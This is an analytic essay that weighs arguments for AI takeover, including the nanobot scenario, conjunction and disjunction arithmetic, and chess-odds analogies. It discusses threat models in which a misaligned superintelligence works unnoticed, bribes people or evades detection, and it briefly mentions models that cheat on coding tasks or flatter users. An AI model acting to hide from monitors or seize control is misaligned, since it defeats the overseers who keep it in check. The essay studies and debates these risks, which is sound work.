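Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, used this research to warn readers about futurists who add lots of neat-sounding details to their predictions. He wanted people to feel each extra detail as a burden, and to notice the word "and" even when nobody had shown them the simpler claim for comparison. He thought the forecasters in Istanbul should have cut their estimates at least fourfold to account for the extra event.

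He proposed measuring absurdity in bits and adding them up, with each bit halving the probability. Suppose there is an even chance that President Reagan will cut support to local governments (1 bit), and it is very unlikely that he will support unwed mothers (4 bits). If the two are unrelated, together they add up to 5 bits, or one chance in 32. People tend to average the two intuitively instead, so the plausible prediction makes the implausible one easier to accept.

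*Burdensome Details* gives the example of a futurist who describes humanity's descent into nanotechnological war, in which China refuses to accept an international control agreement and an arms race follows. Yudkowsky asks how the futurist knows that it will be China. He advises separating the details and asking of each one, "How do we know this detail?" Support for one detail is not support for the others, even when they are told as a single story.

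Several details in Yudkowsky's 2022 passage are open to question, including the diamondoid material, the sunlight and the timer. All three come from older writing, but that isn't evidence that things will happen that way. The word "diamondoid" makes the claim much less probable for anyone who, like Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks a powerful nanofactory is far more likely than a diamondoid one. Yudkowsky later switched to "covalently bonded", which lowers the probability less.

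### Does the nanobot story break his rule?

A person commits the conjunction fallacy only by treating the detailed story as more probable than the general claim. Yudkowsky didn't do that in *AGI Ruin*. He put the general claim first and gave no probability for the story. He may still have relied on the details more than his own advice allows, depending on whether the story was a forecast, a lower bound or an illustration.

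As a forecast, the takeover story would be just the sort of prediction Yudkowsky had warned against. Each stage would have to be possible, the AI would have to choose it over the alternatives, and all the stages would have to happen in order. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their stories are forecasts, and this is a good reason to do so.

As a lower bound, the story carries a lighter burden, because the AI doesn't have to choose the plan. It only has to be true that the plan would work. Still, every stage must succeed. All the probabilities in the next few paragraphs are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the plan has six steps, and each has a 0.8 chance of working if the earlier ones have worked:

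0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

The conjunction rule supports Yudkowsky here. A superintelligence is at least as likely to win somehow as it is to win with this particular plan, so if the plan has a 26% chance of working, the chance that some plan would work is at least 26%. Tversky and Kahneman accept this use of scenarios, writing that they can help show that an outcome is feasible or set bounds on its probability. But 26% is far too low to support Yudkowsky's claim that the AI would win without much trouble. For that, he would need other plans or a general argument about intelligence. Each unnecessary detail lowers the bound, so describing the simplest plan that would work gives a higher one.

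Someone who offers a scenario as an illustration isn't claiming that the scenario itself is probable. A commenter on *Burdensome Details* defended futurists on these grounds in 2007, arguing that most detailed scenarios mean "something like this will happen". His example was *Frankenstein*, which has almost no chance of coming true as written but conveys a warning about reckless experiments. He added that some people will mistake the fictional details for the claim itself.

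Details can be worth giving even when they make a statement less likely to be true. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6–9% inflation can be more useful than a forecast of 3–12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Likewise, a speaker who names nanobots tells the audience more about what the danger might involve. But listeners may come away thinking takeover is more probable because the story was coherent, and Yudkowsky can cause this error in his audience without making it himself. Tversky and Kahneman describe a lawyer who fills gaps in a case with guesses about motive, which makes the case more persuasive but less likely to be true.

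### One plan or several

Somebody who thinks takeover likely can reply that 26% is the chance for a single plan, and a superintelligence would have many to choose from. The general claim is disjunctive, meaning that it is true if any one of several routes works. Suppose there are four routes, each with a 0.3 chance, and whether one works has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one works is

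1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

The general claim is quite probable, even though each route is more likely to fail than to work. Anyone who dismissed the routes one by one as unlikely would miss this.

But now suppose that all four routes need the same thing to be true, that this shared condition has a probability of 0.5, and that if it holds, each route independently works with probability 0.6. Each route still has a 0.3 chance overall, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The chance that at least one works is now

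0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) ≈ 0.49

| Number of routes, each with a 0.3 chance | All independent | All need one shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.97 | just under 0.50 |

Every route fails if the condition fails, so even a thousand routes could not bring the total above 0.5. Once a few routes are listed, adding more that need the same condition barely raises the total, and a fifth would add less than one percentage point. A fifth route with the same 0.3 chance that didn't need the condition would raise the total from 0.49 to 0.64.

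The number of routes therefore matters much less than what they have in common. Nanobots, an engineered plague and a secret robot economy differ greatly as weapons, but all three probably require an AI to work unnoticed for some time while people or machines carry out its instructions. The first two may also require the AI to work out by reasoning much of what would otherwise take slow experiments. The gradual loss of control that Paul Christiano describes needs neither secrecy nor a new weapon, so adding it to a list of three secret attacks supports the general claim more than adding a fourth secret attack would.

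All of these routes share the broader assumption that better planning leads to control of the physical world. Listing weapons doesn't test that assumption, and if it is false, most of the routes fail together.

### How a long list can mislead

People may already underrate claims that could come true in many different ways. Tversky and Kahneman write that thinking in scenarios favours an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. If takeover is the second kind of outcome, listing mechanisms could help correct this mistake.

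Correcting for added detail could go too far. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Their experiments supported this, with unpacking a claim into its parts generally raising its judged probability. People think a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes", though the phrases cover the same deaths.

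"Takeover by nanobots, a plague, hacked robots, manipulation or some other means" should therefore sound more probable than "takeover by some means", regardless of how probable takeover is. Tversky and Koehler also found that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the original claim, so a sceptic could make takeover sound less probable by listing ways an AI might fail, such as broken equipment, a human informer, early discovery or a rival AI.

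The effect does not always hold. Support theory implies that the probabilities people give to a claim and to its opposite should add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. A reader of *Burdensome Details* thought that hearing "or" too often makes listeners suspect the speaker is just guessing. Finding out whether a particular list of AI weapons raises or lowers an audience's estimate would require testing it.

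*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also observes that slightly overestimating the probability of each item on a long list can greatly inflate the total. It adds that people rarely write the estimates down, and usually say only that the case is disjunctive. In the four-route example, if the true chance of each route were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the total, assuming independence, would be 0.34 instead of 0.76. Few people could reliably tell a chance of 0.1 from one of 0.3 when the weapon doesn't exist yet.

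### Soares on what has to go right

The best-known argument that AI ruin is disjunctive comes from Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He wrote it for people who thought he was predicting a narrow and unlikely catastrophe. He argued that ruin happens by default and survival is the narrow target, which doesn't depend on a list of weapons. He put the probability of ruin above 90% within our lifetimes.

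Soares gives a list of things that need to go right, in three groups:

- The world has to leave room for a safe project. For example, a leading organisation needs a workable plan for using its AI and enough time to carry it out, without governments getting in the way.
- Researchers have to solve alignment well enough. They need to see each lethal problem early enough to deal with it, and to do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
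- The organisation that gets there first has to behave well. Its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and it must not leak the technology.

If any one of these failures leads to ruin, survival requires avoiding all of them. With ten independent failures and an invented 0.8 chance of avoiding each, the probability of survival would be about 0.11 and that of ruin about 0.89.

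Soares expected readers to object that the requirements are correlated, and he agreed. A civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the chances of meeting each requirement multiplied together. It also cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems are added to the list. But he thought he was unlikely to be wrong, partly because of how governments had handled COVID-19. He also noted that some requirements can make up for others. For example, a very good technical solution might reduce the need for good management.

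Soares in effect named a shared condition himself and explained why he thought it was unlikely to save us. That is a better argument than a bare list, but most of his confidence depends on one broad judgement about human competence, and a single pandemic is limited evidence for it.

Soares's list also leaves out whether a misaligned AI could defeat us, the question that nanobots were supposed to answer. Titotal objected in the comments that Soares treated an early rogue AI's victory as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. This is a serious gap in an argument that ruin is more than 90% likely. Soares lists many ways to arrive at a misaligned superintelligence, but each leads to ruin only if the superintelligence can then defeat us. If the chance of that were 50%, ruin by this route could not be more than 50% likely, however many ways there were to get alignment wrong.

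Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution did not select us for science, we can barely do arithmetic in our heads, and the program AlphaGo Zero overtook thousands of years of human play at Go after about three days of playing itself. He conceded that Go doesn't prove anything about sciences that depend on physical data. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, could let an AI outperform us at science and engineering. These are reasons to expect a large gap in ability, but they don't establish how much control over the world that gap would give an AI.

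### Multiplying the stages

Critics of the AI-risk argument often do the opposite of what Soares does. They split the argument into stages that must all be true, estimate each one and multiply. Yudkowsky calls the usual mistakes in this procedure the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his three complaints:

- People multiply each stage's ordinary probability, when they should ask how likely it is given that all the earlier stages have happened.
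- They overlook other ways of reaching a stage, and so treat optional steps as necessary.
- They avoid extreme numbers, so anybody who lists enough stages can drive the total towards zero.

The first complaint can make a large difference. If an AI has already managed the first two steps of the six-step plan, it must be very capable, so the later steps should look easier. With invented chances of 0.8 for the first step, 0.9 for the second and 0.95 for each of the remaining four, the chance of completing all six is 0.59, more than double the earlier 0.26. Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to adjust far enough, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds much less than seeing one. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's 2016 campaign for the Republican nomination into six stages.

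Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is not in itself a fallacy, and it gives the right answer if every stage is necessary and each estimate assumes the earlier stages have happened. Yudkowsky's examples also included Jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics would work. Jefftk replied that he had used conditional probabilities and said so in a footnote, and that he had looked for other routes to revival and found none worth including. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, and that his first version had contained too many categories of "other" failure. But he still thought breaking a big question into steps was better than guessing the answer all at once, and pointed out that businesses do this with reasonable success when they estimate how many visitors will become customers.

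*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticises a blogger who divided the case for doom into five stages and multiplied their probabilities to get a low total. Even at 90% per stage the total is 59%, and at 80% it is about one in three. The number of stages is partly up to the presenter. *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument for AI catastrophe with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. At 80% each, these give 64% instead of one in three, though nothing about the world has changed. A consistent person who gave each of the five stages 80% would give the two broader premises about 57% each, but people asked about either list may well say 80%.

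A low estimate reached by multiplying the stages can still be right. A critic has to identify a stage that is optional or a probability that doesn't account for the earlier stages. The same standard applies to estimates that multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive. A useful check is to estimate the risk both ways, once from the steps an AI needs and once from the steps people need to stop it, and look for the assumption that makes the two answers differ.

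### Vague and precise scenarios

In September 2026 the technology site Singularity Hub published an article that arranged AI disaster scenarios from vague to precise and called the precise ones more likely. This ranking does not break the conjunction rule, though it appears to. The rule applies only when the precise scenario is a special case of the vague one, as a feminist bank teller is a special case of a bank teller, and the article's scenarios are not nested in that way.

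"Terrorists use an AI to help them spread a known disease" is more precise than "an AI takes over by some means nobody has thought of", but it isn't an instance of it, so someone can consistently think it more probable, perhaps because the people, the motive and much of the technology already exist. Precision can also be a rough sign of how close a danger is, since it is easier to be specific about things that already exist.

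Precision alone, however, isn't a reason to believe a scenario. When Tversky and Kahneman asked Stanford students which was more representative of a woman at their university, weighing 124–125 pounds or weighing more than 135, most chose the narrow range. When they asked other students which group was larger, most chose the broad one. These categories didn't overlap either, and the precise description fit better but covered fewer people. Singularity Hub's readers therefore need a separate reason to believe each scenario, and they should be wary if the precise ones appeal mainly because they are easier to picture.

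An ordering like this also leaves out the comparison between the specific scenarios and the general claim that includes them all. "Some AI disaster happens" is vaguer than any scenario on the list, and it is at least as probable as the likeliest one. A reader who finds the scenarios more believable as they get more precise could easily forget that.

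## Does the argument fail if the example fails?

If chemists proved that diamondoid bacteria could never work, the nanobot story would be false. The proof might barely or seriously weaken the general claim that a misaligned superintelligence would find some way to win, depending on why the bacteria couldn't work. People who defend the general claim often compare it to a prediction about chess.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

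In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he has no idea what moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make against an ordinary grandmaster. If he tried to guess, he would pick whatever move looked best to him, regardless of which player was moving. He still expects Kasparov to win, and that belief has content because a draw or a loss would count against it.

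His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. That prediction requires knowing that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it and knows the city.

This is a strong defence of the takeover claim. Showing that Kasparov would lose with one line of play doesn't show that he will lose, because he can choose another. Likewise, Yudkowsky isn't a superintelligence, so he may have named a plan that fails. Kokotajlo made this argument in the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, after a reader who had studied materials science suggested that other AI threats might run into engineering problems too. Kokotajlo called the failure of Yudkowsky's first guess "very little evidence" about what a million superintelligences could do. He pointed out that someone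 in the nineteenth century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without being able to say how to build an aeroplane.

But we trust Kasparov because he has already beaten many strong players at the same game. Chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and every game ends with a recorded result. A takeover would depend on physics, engineering and the behaviour of billions of people, with both sides hiding things from each other, and no AI has a record of winning or losing such a contest. The airport example has a similar weakness. The friend has driven through the city before, whereas a superintelligence would be taking a route that nobody has driven, which could be blocked no matter how good the driver is.

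Some of the differences between chess and a real conflict favour the AI. Unlike a chess player, it could bribe people on the other side, invent new technology or act before its opponents know there is a conflict.

### Playing without a queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought there was little point in working through the details of the fight. But chess gives both players the same pieces. In reply, titotal played the chess program Stockfish with some of its pieces missing and reported the results in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*.

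Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. The weaker player's expected score in a game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the gap between the two ratings. Titotal put himself at about 1100 and Stockfish at 3549, which gives him roughly one chance in 1.3 million. Removing pieces changed his results a lot:

| Missing from Stockfish's side | How titotal did |
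|---|---|
| Queen | Won 9 games out of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | Lost about 20 games before his first draw, then took about 30 more to get a win |
| Knight | Lost every game |

With an extra queen, he played safely and exchanged pieces whenever he could, which left Stockfish with too few pieces to set traps. He concluded that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. If people caught a rogue AI while it still relied on them for electricity and servers, they might have a similar advantage. He admitted that the experiment provides very little evidence about how large an advantage they would need.

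Stockfish was probably too easy an opponent for this purpose. It chooses moves that work best against good replies, so when it is far behind it makes little use of the mistakes a weak player is likely to make. Another program, Leela Chess Zero, has versions designed for playing with missing pieces. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in November 2025 one of these played 31 games without a rook against strong players with an average rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at blitz speed and the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. No one won a game with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. In blitz, a person now needs nearly the strength of an International Master to break even against Leela when it plays without its queen.

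Titotal's principle still holds, since no engine can win with only a king. But the advantage people needed was much larger against a program designed to exploit their mistakes. The Leela Chess Zero project also estimates that strong players play about 600 rating points better against its program with 90 minutes than in three-minute games. If the same is true outside chess, people would have a better chance against a takeover that lasts years than against one that lasts a weekend.

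One reader of titotal's experiment objected that catching a rogue AI early is itself a contest of intelligence, because the AI would hide while it was weak. People might therefore not know they had an opponent, unlike a chess player with an extra queen, who knows from the start.

### The boiler and the saboteur

Commenters on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* argued about how much the critique should change anyone's mind about AI risk. One imagined Alice, who warns ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. Bob, an expert on steel and thermodynamics, explains that the boilers are fine, and Alice replies that the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. Alice could still be right, the commenter wrote, but people should notice that she has changed her reason and believe her somewhat less, especially if she founded a group that warns people about the ship.

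Another commenter replied that Alice's theory had always been sabotage. People kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship, and blowing up the boilers was one possible answer.

A further reply turned the saboteur into MacGyver, a television hero who escapes trouble by improvising with whatever is at hand. In this version, Alice publishes 43 reasons to think that MacGyver will sink the ship, and the second involves the boilers. Bob's rebuttal makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't measurably change the commenter's estimate of the chance that the ship will sink. An estimate of 56.4% would stay at 56.4%, because the boilers are not "load-bearing", meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

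The commenter who had introduced Alice then asked what would happen if MacGyver's believers together offered their ten clearest ways for him to sink the ship, and none worked. The commenter argued that this would surely lower the estimate, so learning that one doesn't work should lower it a little. Someone answered with chess again, asking whether you would change your view of MacGyver if you said he could win from a certain position, named ten moves he would play, then tried them yourself and lost.

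It probably shouldn't change your view of his skill, because you were the one playing. It might reasonably make you doubt that the position is winning at all, and that doubt would apply to MacGyver too.

### It matters why the example fails

The four imaginary routes to takeover from the previous section can help here. Each had a 0.3 chance of working. The chance that at least one works was 0.76 if they were independent, and 0.49 if they all needed the same condition, which had a probability of 0.5. Now suppose that somebody refutes the nanobot route. If the routes are independent, the chance that one of the remaining three works is

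1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

If the routes share a condition, the result depends on what was wrong with the nanobots. The problem may be peculiar to them, such as the difficulty of working with diamond. In that case the shared condition is as likely as before, and each remaining route still has a 0.6 chance of working if it holds:

0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 0.47

But the refutation might also be a reason to doubt the condition. If it cuts the condition's probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the total is

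0.2 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 0.19

There is another possibility, which is that we learn the nanobots don't work but have no idea why. The failure is then some evidence against the shared condition, because the nanobots were bound to fail without it and had only a 0.4 chance of failing with it. Bayes' rule gives the condition a new probability of

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

and the total falls to about 0.27.

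| What we learn about the nanobots | Chance that another route works, if all are independent | Chance that another route works, if all share a condition |
|---|---|---|
| They fail for a reason peculiar to them | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| They fail, and we don't know why | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| They fail for a reason that cuts the shared condition to 0.2 | Does not apply | 0.19 |

So MacGyver's believers are nearly right if Bob has only shown that these boilers are unusually sturdy, but wrong if he has found that guards watch every part of the ship, since that would make any sabotage harder. The point about ten failed examples is strongest when nobody can explain the failures. With these numbers, three unexplained failures would lower the probability of the shared condition to about 0.06.

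*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* contains both kinds of objection. The difficulties of imaging a diamond surface and keeping tool tips from sticking together don't apply to a plague or a robot army. Even for nanotechnology, later experiments on silicon have got around some of them. But titotal also argues that thought can't replace experiments, and that people would have a very good chance of catching the project if they looked. Those problems would also affect an engineered plague or a secret robot economy, so they threaten the general claim much more. The evidence for them is weaker, though, because they are predictions about a superintelligence, whereas the difficulties with diamond occurred in a laboratory.

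A commenter who disagreed with titotal thought that an argument about superintelligence needed to rest on physical limits. For example, someone might show that the necessary bonds take more energy to form than a tiny machine could store. Another commenter tried a similar argument about sunlight but got the arithmetic wrong. The commenter assumed 10²⁰ moles of carbon dioxide in the air, 390 kilojoules to turn each mole into diamond, and 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reaching the Earth, and concluded that converting even 1% of the atmosphere would take thousands of years. Those figures give about 12 years for all of the carbon dioxide, and the amount of carbon dioxide assumed is far too high. A sound argument of this kind would rule out a whole class of machines, however clever their designer, but it would not rule out the plague.

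### Sudden, certain and undetected

One participant in the same discussion thought that nanotechnology was necessary after all, but only for the story in which AI kills everyone without warning or visible preparation. In that story, the AI has to replace human infrastructure quickly, which is probably possible if it can build a self-copying nanofactory without a long series of slow, expensive tests, and unlikely otherwise. The participant added that civilisation isn't invulnerable even if the AI can't do this.

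Someone replied that Yudkowsky often says the argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and that this seemed obviously true. Yudkowsky and the first participant could both be right, because Yudkowsky may mean the conclusion that AI wins, whereas the first participant meant that it wins suddenly and without opposition. Another commenter didn't know of any instant, undetectable takeover plan besides nanotechnology that didn't need new physics.

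The claim that takeover is nearly certain also depends partly on nanotechnology, because the slower plans give people years to interfere. *AI 2027* and Christiano explain why people might not interfere, but their explanations depend on politics and economics, where surprises are common.

People could eventually lose control of their future without nanotechnology. It could happen through Karnofsky's millions of human-level AI workers or Christiano's gradual transfer of decisions to machines. A reader who stops believing that nanotechnology would be easy to develop should therefore lose more confidence in "everyone suddenly falls over dead" than in "people end up without control of their future".

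Someone can also think nanotechnology fairly likely and still regard it as a side issue. One commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing power and effectively no useful experiments. The commenter guessed that this group would have about a 40% chance of designing nanotechnology, and that an extremely powerful superintelligence would be more capable still. But the commenter considered Yudkowsky's arguments about nanotechnology mostly unimportant, because weaker AIs would have made humanity obsolete before such a superintelligence existed.

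### Is intelligence the same as power?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that better thinking brings as much control over the world as most routes to takeover require. They argue that real events are chaotic, so beyond a certain point nobody can predict them better than a simple rule of thumb would. Thinking fifty moves ahead is a huge advantage in chess but a much smaller one in business or politics. They therefore expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

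They support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Male chief executives of large companies averaged 6.7 for cognitive ability, compared with 7.4 for doctors, but earned about three times as much. The data suggest that leadership takes more than a high test score. But the scores cover only the range of human ability, so they don't reveal much about a mind far outside it.

The argument from chaos is more important, but it mainly limits plans made long in advance. An AI may not need such a plan if it can react to surprises faster and better than people can. Leela Chess Zero wins without a rook in a similar way, gradually reducing its disadvantage and keeping the position complicated until the human overlooks something. An AI doesn't have to be perfect either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that a program can dominate people without playing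 perfectly. A commenter there mentions chess puzzles that computers fail to solve but people can, because every move in a very long sequence is forced.

Barak and Edelman also object to imagining the contest as humans against AI. People would have AI tools of their own, which could write secure software or design vaccines without having any long-term goals. They suggest comparing a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with one run entirely by AI, and they don't expect the second to have an insurmountable advantage. This is a good answer to Miles, whose amateur has no computer to help. But it assumes that most of the powerful systems will have only short-term goals and that people will stay in charge of them, while *AI 2027* and Christiano predict that people will give up that control.

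Other critics doubt that there are enough clever tricks to find. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* points out that the hero of the television series *Doctor Who* can always think his way out of trouble because the writers make sure there is a way out, whereas many real problems have no vastly more efficient solution for a better mind to find. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* applies similar reasoning to energy. It argues that the physics is so well understood that whatever a superintelligence built would probably be something people had at least considered. This seems right for power stations, but it is less reassuring about persuasion or computer security, which we understand much less well.

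Even a good idea takes work to carry out. In a discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI, one participant used "perspiration" to mean physical experiments and other dealings with the physical world, and gave designing a rocket as an example. The reply was the familiar one that an AI could pay or persuade people to do the physical work. In another online debate, a commenter argued that a superintelligence should have little trouble getting money, since human criminals already steal large amounts of cryptocurrency. A sceptic answered that turning money into a weapon that could kill everyone takes many more steps, any of which might alert somebody.

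Even with plenty of money, an AI would have to wait for experiments, factories and government approvals. These delays are good evidence against a takeover within weeks but much weaker evidence against one that takes twenty years, because a patient AI could wait. To cast doubt on a slow takeover too, a critic needs something like Barak and Edelman's claim that extra intelligence eventually stops producing much extra power.

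### Can anything count against the claim?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of having a theory that explains events only after they happen. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize and mention that their critics think their work will destroy the world. The three also compare the method of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to theology because, they say, it uses long chains of abstract reasoning about immensely powerful beings that don't exist.

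Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the book's claim about what AIs want. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that current training methods will give AIs preferences very different from ours, and they cite cases such as models that cheat on coding tasks or flatter their users. Barnett and colleagues reply that people commonly do these things too, so the cases are better evidence for human-like motives. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that friendly behaviour reveals little, because companies train AIs to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office.

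These objections have little to do with nanobots. If AIs turn out to have kind motives, it hardly matters whether they could build a weapon, but how they could take over still matters if their motives are merely human. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent might also be very dangerous, probably for selfish reasons.

Barnett and colleagues come closer to the question of mechanisms when they discuss timing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to defeat us, and that the methods then have to work the first time on an AI strong enough to win. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between weak and strong AIs is so sharp. They say Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend time in the same middle range, where people can find problems and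 fix them.

Whether that middle range lasts long enough to be useful depends partly on nanotechnology. An AI that could build a nanofactory in weeks might pass through that range before anyone learned much. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to a similar objection by comparing AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. This comparison assumes that people learn nothing useful from AIs while they are still weak.

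The charge of unfalsifiability partly applies to the claim that some mechanism will work. Each game Kasparov plays tests the claim that he will win, but we can't safely run the equivalent test with a misaligned superintelligence, and if the claim about it is true, there might be nobody left to record the result. People can test named mechanisms in advance, at least in part. A speaker who replaces each failed mechanism with "something better" removes that test and needs to offer another.

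Some commenters on the essay answered that logical arguments count too, not just experiments. One wrote that some dangers may not appear until AIs are very capable, and that when researchers do produce an example, people dismiss it as artificial. It is reasonable to act on a theory before a disaster confirms it. An engineer can warn that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried, but we believe the engineer because the theory behind the warning has worked on other bridges. Barnett and colleagues similarly ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an actual hostile superintelligence.

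For mechanisms, such predictions are possible, because people can measure how well intelligence turns into control at levels far below superintelligence. These observations would bear on the general claim without depending on any one weapon:

| Question | Would make the general claim more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Can thought replace experiments? | Each new generation of AI needs far fewer tests to design an unfamiliar machine that works | Better AIs still need about as many tests |
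| Does intelligence help with long-term strategy? | Firms run entirely by AI outperform firms led by people with AI advisers | Both kinds do about equally well over several years |
| Can resources make up for less intelligence? | In safe, controlled contests, AIs overcome larger and larger handicaps | The same handicap keeps working as AIs improve |
| Would people notice? | More capable AIs hide forbidden actions more successfully in tests | Human and AI monitors keep catching them |

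A single result would not settle much, because an AI that fails today may succeed next year, and one that succeeds in a test may still fail in the real world, where people are trying to stop it. The trend across generations of AI would be more informative, especially if both sides said beforehand which results would change their minds. In chess, anyone who had concluded from titotal's games that an extra queen was enough for an amateur to win would have had to reconsider after playing Leela.

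## Why do the details draw ridicule?

Many people who hear about diamondoid bacteria laugh without working out how much a failed example should change their minds. Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing critic of the AI-risk movement, has called this kind of story "patently ridiculous". People may laugh because the technology doesn't exist, the words are made up, the plot sounds like a film, or the speaker isn't an expert. Some of these complaints are objections to the argument, while others concern only how people present it.

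### Machines nobody has built

"That's science fiction" can mean that a technology doesn't exist or that it couldn't exist. Everyone in the debate accepts that nanofactories don't exist, but this does little to weaken a claim about what a future superintelligence could invent.

A critic who means that nobody could build such machines, or that an early superintelligence couldn't build them in time, is raising a real objection. But the critic then has to say which step fails, as Smalley and titotal tried to do, rather than just call the idea ridiculous.

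Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that people would have this technology by 2010. That guess gives sceptics a reason to discount his later confident statements about nanotechnology, though the reason concerns his judgement and not the chemistry.

### Made-up words

As titotal warned, people who look up "diamondoid bacteria" and find no science behind the phrase are likely to conclude that Yudkowsky invented the whole idea. That conclusion would be wrong but reasonable, since a technical-sounding term that appears in no technical paper is often a sign of a crank.

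This complaint is about presentation, since renaming the machines wouldn't change how feasible they are. But most listeners can't check the chemistry, so they rely partly on whether the speaker seems careful. When they find that the speaker coined an impressive term, they may reasonably trust the speaker a little less on other technical points they can't check.

A plainer description can still draw ridicule. The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares describes tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond. In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier called the idea a "Yudkowsky classic". She ends by describing his old beliefs, too, as "fixed, resilient, with the strength of diamond".

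### It sounds like a film

*Will AI really destroy humanity?*, published by the news agency AFP in June 2023, listed ways in which machines might wipe out humanity. It called the cyborg from *The Terminator* a seductive image, "particularly for the media", and reported that experts had rubbished it. The robotics researcher Kerstin Dautenhahn doubted that AI would make machines want to kill all humans. "Robots are not evil," she said. That is a good reply to the film but not to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose AI kills people as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

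Three years later, a columnist was still using films to explain the danger. *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) begins its explanation of the risk with *The Matrix*, *Terminator* and *War Games*, "take your pick". The films give readers the general idea in a few words, but they also make it easy to dismiss, because readers know those stories are made up.

Resembling a film doesn't make a danger less likely, and films have also depicted pandemics and nuclear wars. A more careful complaint is about why writers choose these scenarios. According to AFP, the rules of Hollywood dictate that disasters must be "sudden, immense and dramatic". Screenwriters choose such disasters because audiences enjoy them. When a writer on AI risk describes one, a listener may wonder if the writer also chose it to entertain.

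"Everybody suddenly falls over dead" has all three features. Paul Christiano's slow loss of control has only one, and people rarely compare it to *The Terminator*. So the suspicion is a reason to ask Yudkowsky why he expects the deaths to be sudden, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could take control in a less dramatic way.

### Who is talking

Much of the ridicule is aimed at the people making the argument. AFP reported that many people dismissed Nick Bostrom's ideas as science fiction, partly because he has also argued that we live in a computer simulation and has supported theories close to eugenics. In his Spectator review *The end is nigh* (2025), James Ball mentioned that Yudkowsky wrote Harry Potter fan fiction, adding "yes, really". None of this affects whether a superintelligence could defeat us. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, counts the fan fiction as a triumph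 because he keeps meeting students at MIT who went into AI safety after reading it.

Complaints about expertise deserve more attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the exchange, including Coxon's statement that he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a political scramble. He thought journalists had assumed that the people who make the technology know best.

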